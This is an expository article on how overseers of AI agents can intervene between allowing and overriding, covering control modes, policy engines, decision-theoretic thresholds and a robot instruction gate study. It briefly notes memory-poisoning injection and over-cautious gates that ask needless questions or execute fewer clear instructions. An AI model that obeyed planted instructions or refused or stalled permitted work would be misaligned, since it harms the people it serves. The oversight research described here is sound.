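# Graduated versus binary intervention in AI oversight

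## What an overseer can do between allowing and overriding

In graduated intervention, the supervisor of a learned AI system has at least one option between letting the system act and taking the decision away from it. Binary intervention offers only those two options. The choice between them comes up wherever a learned system does work that someone else is responsible for, whether it moves a robot arm, runs commands on a company's servers or advises a doctor on a diagnosis. Control engineers, machine-learning researchers and psychologists have mostly worked on this choice separately, and the same mechanism often has a different name in each field.

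### Agent, overseer and override

The *agent* is the learned system that takes or proposes actions, or advises someone who acts. The *overseer* is the person, program or model that can limit, replace or stop what the agent does. At each step, both face a *state*, which is the current situation, including what the agent has done so far. An *action* changes something outside the agent, while *advice* does so only if someone follows it.

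A mid-sized company might use a language model as a purchasing agent, with access to the stock database, supplier catalogue, e-mail and ordering system. Staff tell it what they need, and it compares offers and places orders. The company can let it order freely, limit it to recommending purchases from a list of approved suppliers and have the department place the orders, or require it to hand the order to a human buyer, who starts again from the beginning.

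Handing the order to the buyer is an *override* because the overseer replaces the agent's decision with its own or with a stop. The *fallback policy* is the trusted but usually less capable behaviour that then takes over. Here it is the buyer's careful, slow routine. For simple stock items, it could be a rule that reorders last quarter's quantity.

In some states the choice is easy. An order for printer paper from the usual supplier can go through, while a first order of 80,000 euros from a firm whose bank details changed yesterday should go to the buyer. The choice is harder for a replacement pump from a supplier the company last used two years ago, at a price somewhat above the old invoice. The agent is probably right about this order, but allowing it puts money at risk, and sending it to the buyer leaves a machine idle for a day. This is a *borderline state*, in which neither allowing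 nor overriding is clearly better on the available evidence.

Two quantities make the comparison exact. Write V(s, m) for the *intervention value* of mode m in state s, that is, the expected result of using m there, which the overseer compares with the expected result of letting the agent continue. *Regret* is the shortfall against the best choice available in that state:

regret(s, m) = max over m′ of V(s, m′) − V(s, m)

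Suppose that for the pump, free ordering is worth 300 euros to the company, leaving the order to the buyer is worth 250, and ordering from the approved list is worth 380. An overseer who has only the first two options allows free ordering, which has no regret measured against those two but a regret of 80 euros measured against all three. If the list were worth only 280 euros, adding it would bring no benefit, and an overseer who chose it would lose 20 euros compared with free ordering. Adding an option can never make the best choice worse, but it gives the overseer more ways to miss that choice. The losses at which a middle option becomes worthwhile are a question for decision theory.

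### The modes in between

The *advisory scope* is the range of recommendations or proposals that the agent may make and have considered. *Advisory restriction* narrows that range but lets the agent keep working within it. The purchasing agent, for example, still compares and ranks offers, but only from approved suppliers. The term is not established in the literature, but *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a close match, a restricted diagnostic mode for a clinical support agent. If the agent tries to open the records of patients outside its clinician's care, it enters this mode, in which it can still summarise authorised charts and cite medical guidelines but cannot issue new queries or change data. The paper proposes this design but reports no test of it.

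An overseer can remove some of an agent's actions without limiting what it may recommend. The purchasing agent might lose the payment tool but remain free to suggest any supplier. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this masking. AgentWarden, the framework in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), does it in two places. For a summarising session, it tells the agent that it has four tools and also adds the forbidden tools to a deny list in the agent's software configuration. *MI9* (2025), a governance framework for agents, can restrict planning. The agent finishes its current task but cannot begin a new round of planning or change its goals until a person has reviewed the case.

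The overseer can also replace one action and return control to the agent at the next step. For example, if the agent tries to order 500 filters from a new supplier, the overseer can send the order to the usual supplier instead and let the agent handle the next request. This is strictly a one-step override, and it is a middle mode only in comparison with taking over the whole task.

An overseer can correct an action slightly and keep most of what the agent chose. If the agent tries to order 500 filters and the budget covers only 300, the overseer can cut the order to 300 and leave the supplier, price and delivery date unchanged. Control engineers build safety filters that work this way. A safety filter detects a proposed action that could later lead to a violation and modifies it, in many designs by replacing it with the nearest safe action. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation,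 with a hypothetical dialogue in which the filter changes an assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Blending mixes the agent's action with the one the fallback policy would take. For a quantity the mixture is a weighted average,

a = (1 − λ) · a_agent + λ · a_fallback

where λ = 0 amounts to allowing and λ = 1 to overriding. If the agent wants 500 filters, the reorder rule gives 300 and λ is 0.5, the company buys 400. The method needs actions that one can average. There is no halfway point between two suppliers, or between signing a contract and leaving it unsigned.

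An overseer can let an agent propose actions but not execute them. The purchasing agent, for example, would fill in the order form, and the head of department would send it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes a pure case among language models. The advisor can read the whole record of the task and recommend next steps, but it cannot use tools, act on the environment or submit an answer, and the model that does the work may follow, adapt or ignore the recommendation. The advisor is the stronger model, so the arrangement is meant to help rather than to restrain, but the division of powers would be the same if the aim were restraint. *MI9* describes a version in which the agent's tool calls return realistic responses without carrying out the action. The purchasing agent would receive an order confirmation although no order had reached a supplier, and the overseer could watch what it did next.

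An overseer can ask a question and hold the action until an answer arrives. It might ask the agent why it passed over last year's supplier, ask the employee whether the pump has to come this week, or have a second system check the price. Similarly, the supervisor model in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) can send a question to a separate verification agent and add the findings to the record that the working agent reads. It can also approve a step, correct what the agent has observed, or offer guidance.

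An overseer can limit how fast the agent acts without restricting which actions it can take. The company might cap it at five orders an hour, or hold each order for a day before release. This doesn't improve any single order, but bad orders accumulate more slowly and someone has time to notice them.

The overseer can also pass the task to a weaker or safer model, such as a small program that can only repeat earlier orders. Work continues, but at a lower standard. This comes close to an override with the small program as the fallback policy, because the buying agent no longer has any part in the decision. A company whose only options were this and letting the agent order freely would be running a binary scheme.

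Designers can combine these modes. The purchasing agent's middle setting already does, because the approved list limits what the agent can recommend and the words "only recommend" prevent it from making purchases. The modes also have no fixed ranking by strictness. Whether a one-day delay is stricter than the loss of the payment tool depends on the purchase.

### Three uses of the word "graduated"

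A graduated scheme is an alternative to binary intervention only if its strength varies with the current state. In one afternoon, a purchasing agent may order paper freely, may only recommend a pump from the approved list, and must hand an unusual contract to the buyer. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) contrasts a global strategy, which supervises all states equally, with a human supervisor, who may be very strict in safety-critical states and much less strict elsewhere. A permanent restriction, such as never giving the agent the payment tool, does not qualify because it only narrows the agent's job, and the overseer may still have only two options in each state.

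People also speak of graduated autonomy when an agent earns more freedom over months. The company might let a new agent place orders up to 200 euros in its first quarter and up to 2,000 after a clean record. The limit depends on the agent's record, not on the particular order. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, contains a related scale with six levels, T0 to T5. The scale grades how strong a claim the evidence supports about a whole deployed system, and it doesn't cover what an overseer should do at a given moment.

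Escalation after repeated violations resembles a disciplinary procedure, with a warning first, then a restriction, then removal. *MI9* partly works this way, since it reserves emergency termination for cases where milder containment has failed. Under this approach, a harmless order can trigger a harsh response because of violations in earlier orders.

A company can use all of these together, and a count of recent violations may well be one feature of the state. But evidence for one doesn't necessarily support another. For example, proof that a company can safely widen an agent's limits over six months is no reason to think that a middle mode helps with the pump.

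### Who recommends it, and in what terms

Graduated responses are now common advice to developers of AI agents. Under current guidance, developers should build a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow, and a range of responses that escalates from throttling and pausing to isolation and then full termination. The company that deploys the agent sets the thresholds in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. Khan and colleagues propose much the same range as an alternative to what they call a binary decision, "allow vs. kill". Theirs runs from rate limits on individual tool calls to a kill switch from which the agent does not recover. They want to contain low-risk anomalies without halting productive work.

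*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through their own operation, lists several ways an overseer can respond when a monitor raises an alarm. The overseer can freeze the suspect part of the agent's state, remove it from the material the agent retrieves, reduce the agent's authority, pause its calls to outside services, make it plan again from a clean start, or call in a human. Several of these address the cause of the problem. If an instruction planted in a purchasing agent's memory leads to a bad order, removing the instruction keeps it from causing another, which blocking the order would not do.

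*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that overriding a robot by stopping it at once can be dangerous when it is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with a person. The appropriate response may instead be to move it into whatever condition carries the least risk for that task. The survey accordingly defines governability as the ability of authorised people or supervisory mechanisms to observe, constrain, interrupt, degrade, recover or transfer execution.

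Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the idea a mathematical form. Before each step a program outside the agent, the policy engine, examines who the agent is, what it has done so far in the task, what it is about to do, and what the organisation's other agents have been doing. Each policy j turns this into a number π_j between 0 and 1, the probability that the step would violate that policy. The engine combines the numbers into one score:

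v = 1 − ∏ (1 − π_j)

The score is the probability that the step breaks at least one policy, if violations of different policies are independent. For example, if the pump order has a 0.3 probability of breaking one policy and a 0.2 probability of breaking another, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

A decision function then maps the score to one of three outcomes, using thresholds that each organisation chooses. On a pass, the step goes ahead. On a steer, the engine pauses the task and may add a hint to the agent's context, request human approval or alert someone responsible. The task then resumes from where it stopped. On a block, the engine prevents the action, ends the task as a failure and escalates the incident.

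An organisation wants to maximise the value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a risk budget. An engine that blocks everything meets any budget but completes no tasks. Steering, the middle outcome, is useful because it can add a step to the record, such as a manager's approval, that lowers the risk scores of later steps, so the task may finish within the budget.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company behind their reference implementation, an engine whose scores are still severity ratings rather than calibrated probabilities. The formalism also has a gap, because its decision function depends only on the score v. A missing approval and a breach of an information barrier (which keeps, say, a bank's advisers and traders from sharing data) both score 1, so the function has to treat them alike, even though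 a quick request to a manager would fix only the missing approval.

Similar labels can also refer to different powers. In an experiment on code understanding in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a coach receives reports from a panel of judges and chooses PASS, HINT or REJECT at each of the agent's turns. REJECT is much milder than a block, because the coach returns the agent's attempted conclusion with a diagnosis and the agent continues working.

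Researchers have made less progress on choosing among the middle modes than on deciding whether to intervene. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on AI systems that adapt to the people they work with, and concludes that the field has calibrated whether to act better than how to act. Researchers have workable methods for deciding when a system should defer, ask or abstain. For example, a robot can use a calibrated measure of its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. But researchers have mostly studied the choice of intervention, its form and its timing separately.

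The review distinguishes seven families of intervention, including friction (deliberately making it harder to accept advice without thought), deferral, requests for help, and timing. Nine of the 50 works use a learned policy for intervening, six use rules or thresholds, and the rest fix a single intervention in advance. Moghaddam and Alipour judge rules easy to inspect but brittle when conditions shift. Learned policies fit the individual better but raise questions of assurance that almost none of the works address. In many of these interventions the AI system intervenes on a person, the reverse of an overseer restraining an agent, so the finding applies to oversight only by analogy. It still matches the gap in the policy engine, whose single score measures how worrying a step is but does not indicate which remedy fits.

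### The case for two options

The simplicity of a binary scheme has practical value. Kaptein and colleagues recommend three outcomes but observe that most policies organisations need are binary threshold rules that check whether a required step has occurred, whether the data exceed a sensitivity level, or whether the agent has used up its allowed steps. Six of the eight example policies in their paper are binary threshold rules. Such rules take few resources to run and are easy to audit. A compliance officer can read one and predict what it will do with tomorrow's order, which is harder when the outcome depends on a weighted score and two thresholds.

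A binary overseer is also easier to test. It has one boundary to place and two switches to check, into the override and out of it. With three modes there are six possible switches, and with five there are twenty. An order can be lost or sent twice during any of them.

A fixed line also suits formal proof, because nobody has to prove that a program judged the state correctly. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes leaving the AI model unverified and proving properties of the conventional software between the model and the outside world. Its test case is PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. The proof has to show that the software enforces the safety rules for every typed action the model could emit. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model's ability, training or strategy, but it does require every outside effect to pass through the verified interface. A designer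 could still put milder modes inside a verified boundary, but the choice among them would need a different kind of evidence.

Intermediate interventions can also make it unclear who made a decision. The company knows who chose an order when the purchasing agent orders freely or the buyer takes over. But if blending produces an order for 400 filters, nobody chose 400, and the company can't explain the number from either the agent's log or the reorder rule. Responsibility can also be unclear, though less obviously, when proposals wait for approval. A human officially makes the decision, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer facing too much context under time pressure may be no more than a rubber stamp.

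Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be designed so that people can interrupt them and can disregard, override or reverse their output, although these duties do not yet apply. A graduated scheme for such a system therefore has to keep the override alongside any intermediate options.

The value of options between allowing and overriding depends on how well overriding works. If the buyer answers within minutes and seldom errs, the overseer can hand the pump order to the buyer, and an approved list adds little. But if the buyer has forty orders waiting, or the agent is a robot carrying a load, overriding is slow or unsafe. An overseer that can only allow or override will then often allow actions it would rather limit.

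## When a middle option is worth its cost

For any single order, the purchasing agent's approved list may look like the wrong choice in hindsight. If the order was good, free ordering would have worked just as well and cost less. If it was bad, the buyer would have done better to block it, since the list may let some of the harm through. The list can still be the best choice beforehand, when nobody knows whether the order is good, because it does only slightly worse than the better option in either case. Decision theory gives exact conditions for this.

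### Yao's two thresholds

The computer scientist Yiyu Yao derived a rule for three-way decisions from rough set theory, a method for classifying objects whose recorded attributes are too coarse to determine whether they belong to a category. A decision maker can accept an object as a member of the category, reject it, or defer. Each choice carries one loss if the object belongs to the category and another if it doesn't, and the rule is to make the choice with the lowest expected loss. Lang and Cai (2015), in *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function*, restate the result using two thresholds. The decision maker accepts when the probability of membership is at least α, rejects when it is at most β, and defers in between.

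An overseer can use the same rule by reading "accept" as allow, "reject" as override and "defer" as restrict. Suppose the purchasing company agrees on these losses, in any unit it likes:

| | Order is good | Order is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 20 |
| Restrict | 1 | 2 |
| Override | 4 | 0 |

Paying a fraudulent supplier costs 20. Sending a good order to the buyer costs 4, because a machine stands idle in the meantime. The approved list adds 1 to the cost of a good order and reduces the damage from a bad one to 2.

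If p is the probability that the order is good, the expected losses are

allow: 20(1 − p)

restrict: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

override: 4p

At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 2.0 for allowing the order, 1.1 for restricting it and 3.6 for overriding it. A binary overseer, which can only allow or override, would allow the order. Restricting it instead nearly halves the expected loss.

The thresholds are the probabilities at which restricting ties with one of its neighbours. With A, R and O for the losses of allowing, restricting and overriding,

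α = (A_bad − R_bad) / [(A_bad − R_bad) + (R_good − A_good)]

β = (R_bad − O_bad) / [(R_bad − O_bad) + (O_good − R_good)]

For the purchasing company, α = 18/(18 + 1) = 18/19, or about 0.95, and β = 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5. It should allow orders whose probability of being good is above 18/19, override those below 2/5 and restrict the rest. Yao's rule assumes that restricting a good order costs at least as much as allowing it but strictly less than overriding it, and that restricting a bad order costs at least as much as overriding it but strictly less than allowing it. A middle band also requires α > β.

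Each threshold depends on only two of the three options. If the loss from a bad order rises from 20 to 100, α rises to 98/99 but β stays at 2/5, so the company restricts some orders that it used to allow and overrides no more than before. A binary overseer has only one threshold, which would rise from 5/6 to 25/26, so it would start sending orders with p = 0.9 to the buyer, at an expected loss of 3.6 each.

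A slower buyer has the opposite effect. If overriding a good order costs 8 instead of 4, α stays the same but β falls to 2/9, so the company now restricts many doubtful orders it would have overridden before.

### A test for the third option

Without the list, the company would switch from overriding to allowing at p = 5/6, where both have an expected loss of 10/3, or about 3.33. A binary overseer does worst at this point. Restriction has an expected loss of 7/6 there, or about 1.17, so it is clearly worth having.

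If the costs of restricting triple to 3 and 6, its expected loss at 5/6 rises to 3.5, above the 3.33 of the other two options. The formulas then give α = 14/17 and β = 6/7. Because α is now below β, there is no middle band, and the company is left with the single cut at 5/6.

Comparing the options where allowing and overriding tie is enough to show whether restriction is ever the best choice. In a graph of expected loss against p, the better of allowing and overriding follows one straight line up to the tie and another after it. The expected loss from restriction is a single straight line. It is no lower than the loss from overriding at p = 0 and no lower than the loss from allowing at p = 1. If it is no lower at the tie either, it can't be lower anywhere in between.

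Written out and simplified, the test is

(R_good − A_good)/(O_good − A_good) + (R_bad − O_bad)/(A_bad − O_bad) < 1

Restricting is the best option for some band of probabilities that an order is bad only if two ratios add up to less than 1. The first is the extra cost of restricting a good order divided by the extra cost of overriding it. The second is the extra cost of restricting a bad order divided by the extra cost of allowing it. For the purchasing company, the sum is 1/4 + 2/20 = 0.35, so the costs of restricting could grow by a factor of about 2.86 before the band closed. Tripling them would bring the sum to 1.05.

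The test also shows which costs matter most. If the good-order cost is 1, the list can let through up to 15 of the 20 units of harm and still be the best choice for some orders. If the bad-order cost is 2, the list becomes useless once it adds 3.6 to the cost of a good order. The restriction is therefore more likely to fail here because it hinders good orders than because it lets harm through, though designers may worry more about the harm.

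An option that only averages the losses of the two extremes never passes the test. If the company sent half of all orders to the buyer at random, the expected loss would be 2 on a good order and 10 on a bad one, and 2/4 + 10/20 is exactly 1. Blending the agent's action with the fallback's also fails if losses are proportional to the size of the error. Blending helps only when half an error causes less than half the loss of a whole one, for example if a small surplus of filters fits in the storeroom but a large one needs rented space.

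In 1970, C. K. Chow studied an earlier version of this rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. He called declining the reject option, though in Yao's terms it is a deferral. With two possible answers, a cost of 1 for either error and a cost of d for declining, the test becomes 2d < 1, so declining makes sense only if it costs less than half as much as an error.

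Lang and Cai give a kitchen example with more lopsided costs. A cook has five eggs in a bowl and is about to add a sixth. If the sixth is bad, it spoils the other five, but cracking it into a separate bowl first only adds some washing-up. Suppose the cook could also throw the sixth egg away unopened, which wastes it if it was good. By the test, the separate bowl is then worth using only if washing it costs less than five-sixths of an egg.

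Their main interest is in losses that change over time. In one of their worked examples, all the losses except those for correct decisions rise steadily, and the thresholds become

α(t) = (t + 11)/(4t + 14) and β(t) = (2t + 6)/(3t + 12)

At t = 0, deferring is the best choice between 0.50 and 0.79. The formulas cross at about t = 2.5, and after that deferring is never the best choice. A company that sets its thresholds once, from last year's prices and staffing, could therefore be running a middle mode that is no longer useful.

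Even a wide band may contain no cases. Boffa and Ciucci (2023), in *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions*, require β < α but note that one or two of the three regions may still be empty. If every order is either almost certainly fine or plainly suspect, none will fall in the company's band. Compared with the better of the other two options, restriction saves 2.17 at p = 5/6, 0.9 at p = 0.9 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. The total saving over a year depends on how many orders fall near each of these values of p.

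### How an extra option can do harm

An extra option can't hurt an overseer who knows p and the losses exactly, but a real overseer has to estimate both.

Suppose that 98% of orders from one group of suppliers are good, but the overseer estimates each order's probability of being good at 0.9. A binary overseer would still allow them, at an expected loss of 0.4 per order. An overseer with the list would restrict them, which more than doubles the expected loss, to 1.02. If only 60% of the orders are good and the estimate is still 0.9, the expected loss per order is 8 for the binary overseer and only 1.4 for the overseer with the list.

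With these numbers, the list protects an overseer who trusts the agent too much from larger losses in exchange for a small one. It creates a recurring loss for an overseer who trusts the agent too little, who may restrict the agent mistakenly on every order and lose up to 2 each time.

The losses are uncertain too, and the company probably knows least about those of the middle mode. It can estimate the other losses from years of invoices and fraud cases. If it believes that the new list costs 1 for a good order and 2 for a bad one, when the true figures are 3 and 6, it will restrict an order at p = 0.9. The expected loss is then 3.3, compared with 2.0 for allowing the order.

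Coarse confidence estimates make this worse. Suppose a monitor gives the same probability to every order that raises no warning, and most orders raise none. If that probability is 0.94, just below the upper threshold of 0.947, the overseer restricts all of these orders, but if it is 0.95, the overseer allows them all. A difference of 0.01 then changes how the company treats most of its purchases, and the middle band no longer separates doubtful orders from ordinary ones.

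Finally, a third mode takes work to build, test and maintain, and this overhead is spread over all orders, including those that never use it. If one order in ten has p = 0.9 and the others fall outside the band, the list saves 0.09 per order on average, so any overhead above that would outweigh the benefit.

### CATWAY, a three-way gate for robots

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applied Yao's rule to robots that receive their instructions through a language model. Before the robot acts, a gate decides whether it should execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. An infeasible instruction needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. The losses are:

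| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The purchasing example borrowed the clear and unsafe columns. With four conditions, the two thresholds become two inequalities. The gate executes if

p_clear > 5 p_ambiguous + 2 p_infeasible + 18 p_unsafe

When the robot doesn't execute an instruction, it refuses if 4 p_infeasible + 5 p_unsafe > 3 and otherwise asks. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 is all ambiguity, the right-hand side of the execution condition is 0.5 and the robot executes. If half of the remainder is danger, the right-hand side is 1.15 and the robot asks. Kaptein and colleagues' policy engine uses a single score, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

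The probabilities come from eleven calls to the language model. In ten, the model names the condition that fits the instruction, and each answer counts as a vote. In the eleventh, it rates ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on scales from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting categories, then combines the votes and ratings into four probabilities. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and used it unchanged in every test.

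The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, for six configurations. They covered 441 further household instructions, 181 instructions from two new settings (an assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot), and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers that contains no unsafe instructions.

CATWAY's competitors included a direct prompt, which asks the model to choose whether to execute, ask or refuse, and a cost-aware prompt, which also states the losses. In the unguarded agent, the model writes a plan for the robot, and the first step of the plan counts as the decision. Other gates used the same ten votes. The conformal set rule forms a set of plausible conditions and asks unless the set points to one action. The top-probability rule acts on the most likely condition if its probability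 is high enough. The vote-only gate applies the same minimum-loss rule as CATWAY but leaves out the ratings.

| Method | Model calls | Household | New robot settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Vote-only gate | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Top-probability rule | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
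| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY had a mean loss of 0.28 per instruction, averaged over the six configurations, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the two prompts and the unguarded agent. Its loss was significantly lower than that of all three in every configuration.

CATWAY's advantage was weaker outside the household setting. It did significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons in the new robot settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and significantly worse in none. But it beat the cost-aware prompt significantly in only two of six configurations on each set, and it didn't differ significantly from the conformal or top-probability rules. A company limited to one model call per decision could reasonably just give a good model the cost-aware prompt, which tells it how serious each kind of error is.

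CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration. Over 852 decisions, it refused 849 times and asked three times. But the vote-only gate and the conformal set rule also executed none, and the direct prompt executed only one, so most of the unsafe instructions were evidently easy to recognise. CATWAY's caution also led it to execute fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% against 92% for the direct prompt.

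The study has several limitations. The gate only judged text, so no robot moved. Derner chose the losses himself rather than obtaining them from operators. He selected CATWAY from 120 variants using the calibration data alone, but he had already seen test results when he defined the variants and the selection rule. An AI assistant drafted the instructions for the new settings, and one person checked them.

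### Where good estimates mattered

The vote-only gate shows what coarse confidence does to a middle option. The models' ten votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the configuration. The gate therefore has to decide how far to trust ten identical answers. It does this with a number ν, which acts like a few imaginary votes for each condition. After ten votes for "clear",

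p_clear = (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν)

and each of the other conditions gets ν/(10 + 4ν). Putting these values into the rule for executing gives 10 + ν > 25ν, so the gate executes only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417.

In the calibration data, ν was 0.398 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.447 for Gemma 4, both without reasoning, which correspond to p_clear values of 0.897 and 0.886. The Luna gate executed every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote, while the Gemma gate asked about every one. Claude Haiku without reasoning had a ν of 0.562, which was also too high for its gate to execute on a unanimous vote. The vote-only gates for Gemma and Haiku executed no clear instructions in any test.

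Asking a question even after Gemma's votes were unanimously "clear" was defensible for household instructions, where 38 of 199 such votes were wrong. In the new robot settings, all 42 were right, so each question the gate asked after them was needless. The gate lost 0.271 per instruction there, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt to the same model. Derner calculates that the gate would have lost only 0.039 with a slightly lower ν of 0.398.

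The ratings removed this cliff edge. In the new settings, CATWAY executed between 89% and 100% of the instructions that had received unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the configuration. On the calibration data, replacing the votes with the combined estimate lowered the mean loss from 0.374 to 0.251 under the same decision rule. Derner tried other rules on the combined estimate, but none lowered the loss further.

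On the household test, the choice of rule mattered about as much as the choice of estimate. Outside that test, the conformal set rule also avoided most of the damage using only the votes. Either better probabilities or a rule that depends less on their exact values can therefore remedy the vote-only failure.

### No test without the middle action

Neither the 120 variants nor the competing methods include a gate that can only execute or refuse. The study therefore compares ways of using three options and does not measure what the third one adds.

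Under this loss table, even a perfect binary gate would have done worse than CATWAY. The correct response to an ambiguous instruction is to ask, which has a loss of zero. A binary gate cannot ask, so its best option is to refuse, which has a loss of 3. Of the 441 household test instructions, 87 are ambiguous, so a binary gate that recognised every condition perfectly would have an average loss of 3 × 87/441, or about 0.59 per instruction, more than twice CATWAY's.

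The closest thing to a test is a recalculation with the costs of asking tripled. This closes the band between clear and unsafe instructions, as it did for the purchasing company. But the gate keeps its middle action for ambiguous instructions, because the cost of asking about them is zero and tripling doesn't change it. CATWAY's household loss rises from 0.277 to 0.488, almost the same as the conformal set rule's 0.493.

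### Asking and restricting

CATWAY's middle action is to ask a question, which gathers information for a second decision, but a restriction may not gather any. When the agent orders the pump from the approved list, the purchase is complete, and the company may never learn whether unrestricted ordering would have gone well.

The two therefore earn their value in different ways. Suppose a question costs q, and κ is the expected loss from the decision that follows the answer. Derner shows that asking is best when

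q + expected κ < the smaller of the losses from executing and refusing now

If the answer always led to the right decision, κ would be zero and asking would carry a loss of q for any instruction. The loss of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction allows for a wrong decision after the answer. For example, the question itself could account for a loss of 1, and a 1 in 20 chance that the person insists and the robot then causes a loss of 20 would add an expected loss of 1.

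In the experiment, a scripted reply clarified each ambiguous instruction and confirmed all the others with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Real people may be away, misunderstand the question or give another ambiguous answer, and any of these would raise q or κ.

For the pump order, asking the employee whether it is urgent could settle the matter if the employee replies within minutes. If the reply takes until the next day, the approved list may be better because work continues in the meantime. But one answer may settle a series of similar orders, while the drawbacks of a restriction recur with each order.

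Yao's thresholds apply to both, since the rule uses only the losses. But the company can't take the losses for its approved list from an experiment with questions. It would have to find out how much the list adds to the cost of good orders and how much harm bad orders would still cause.

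## Matching the strength of oversight to the state

Yao's rule treats every order as a separate decision with the same table of losses. Neither assumption suits an agent that works through a long task. A delivery robot that stops at the kerb to ask permission loses a little time, while one that stops halfway across the road is in danger, so the losses from the same mode depend on the state. Each decision also affects which states come next. Several formal models therefore make the choice of oversight part of a plan for the whole task.

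### Planning the level of autonomy

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that plans how much human involvement each of its actions should have. A competence-aware system, as they call it, can act at several levels of autonomy, four in their main example:

| Level | Who acts | Feedback the robot can receive |
|---|---|---|
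| 0, no autonomy | A person performs the action | None |
| 1, verified | The robot acts after a person approves, and otherwise stays where it is | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The robot acts while a person watches and can take over | Takeover or silence |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

Level 0 amounts to overriding the robot, and level 3 to allowing it to act. At level 1 the robot can only propose actions, and at level 2 it acts freely until the person steps in.

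The planning state is a pair (s, l), where s is an ordinary planner's description of the world, such as the robot's position and the traffic at the next crossing, and l is the level at which the robot has just been operating. The robot chooses both its next action and the level at which to carry it out. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, counting the cost of the actions, the cost of operating at each level and the cost to the human. The last two can depend on the previous level as well as the new one, so changing levels can add to the total cost.

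To compare levels, the robot has to predict what the human will do. Suppose each request for approval carries a penalty of 2 and manual control carries a penalty of 5. If the operator approves nine requests in ten at a quiet crossing, the robot needs 1.1 requests on average, for a total penalty of 2.2, and should ask for approval. If the operator approves only one in four at a busy crossing, the robot needs four requests on average, for a total penalty of 8, and should hand over control straight away.

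An autonomy profile lists the permitted levels for each action in each state. Basich and colleagues consider a car that must pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Their initial profile permits levels 0 and 1 before the car pulls out, but levels 0 and 2 once it is in that lane. The car cannot safely stop there and wait for an answer, so supervision (level 2) has to replace approval (level 1). The suitable middle mode can therefore change within seconds.

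The robot starts with a rough guess at how the human will respond and updates it after every approval, refusal or takeover. To learn about levels it hasn't used yet, it tries neighbouring levels, more often those with a lower expected cost, but it must get human permission before using one outside its profile. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

They define competence as the optimal level for an action in a given state if the robot knew exactly how the human would respond. Competence depends on both the robot and the human, so a nervous operator who refuses most requests lowers the competence of a capable robot. Their main theorem shows that the robot eventually chooses the optimal level in every state, whatever it first assumes about the human.

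The theorem assumes that the human nearly always responds the same way to the same query, and that the responses follow a fixed pattern that depends only on the current situation. The robot must also keep meeting every combination of state and action, and its estimates must converge. Finally, the human must be willing to allow every level on some path from the starting level to the best one.

The lowest-cost level may still be a poor one. A follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020), points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee how high the robot's competence will be. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell them apart. The operator approves only the push doors, but the answers look random to the robot, so it may end up asking for help at every door. The paper's method treats this apparent inconsistency as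 a sign that the robot's description of the world lacks a feature, and searches the sensor data for one that explains the answers. In a simulated delivery task, this raised the robot's competence and lowered its costs. An overseer has the same problem, since it can adapt its response only to differences that appear in its description of the state.

In the original experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus with crosswalks and doors. At these obstacles it could at first use only levels 0 and 1. When it repeated a single route, the share of its actions at each level changed as follows:

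| Level | First episode | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| 2, supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0, no autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

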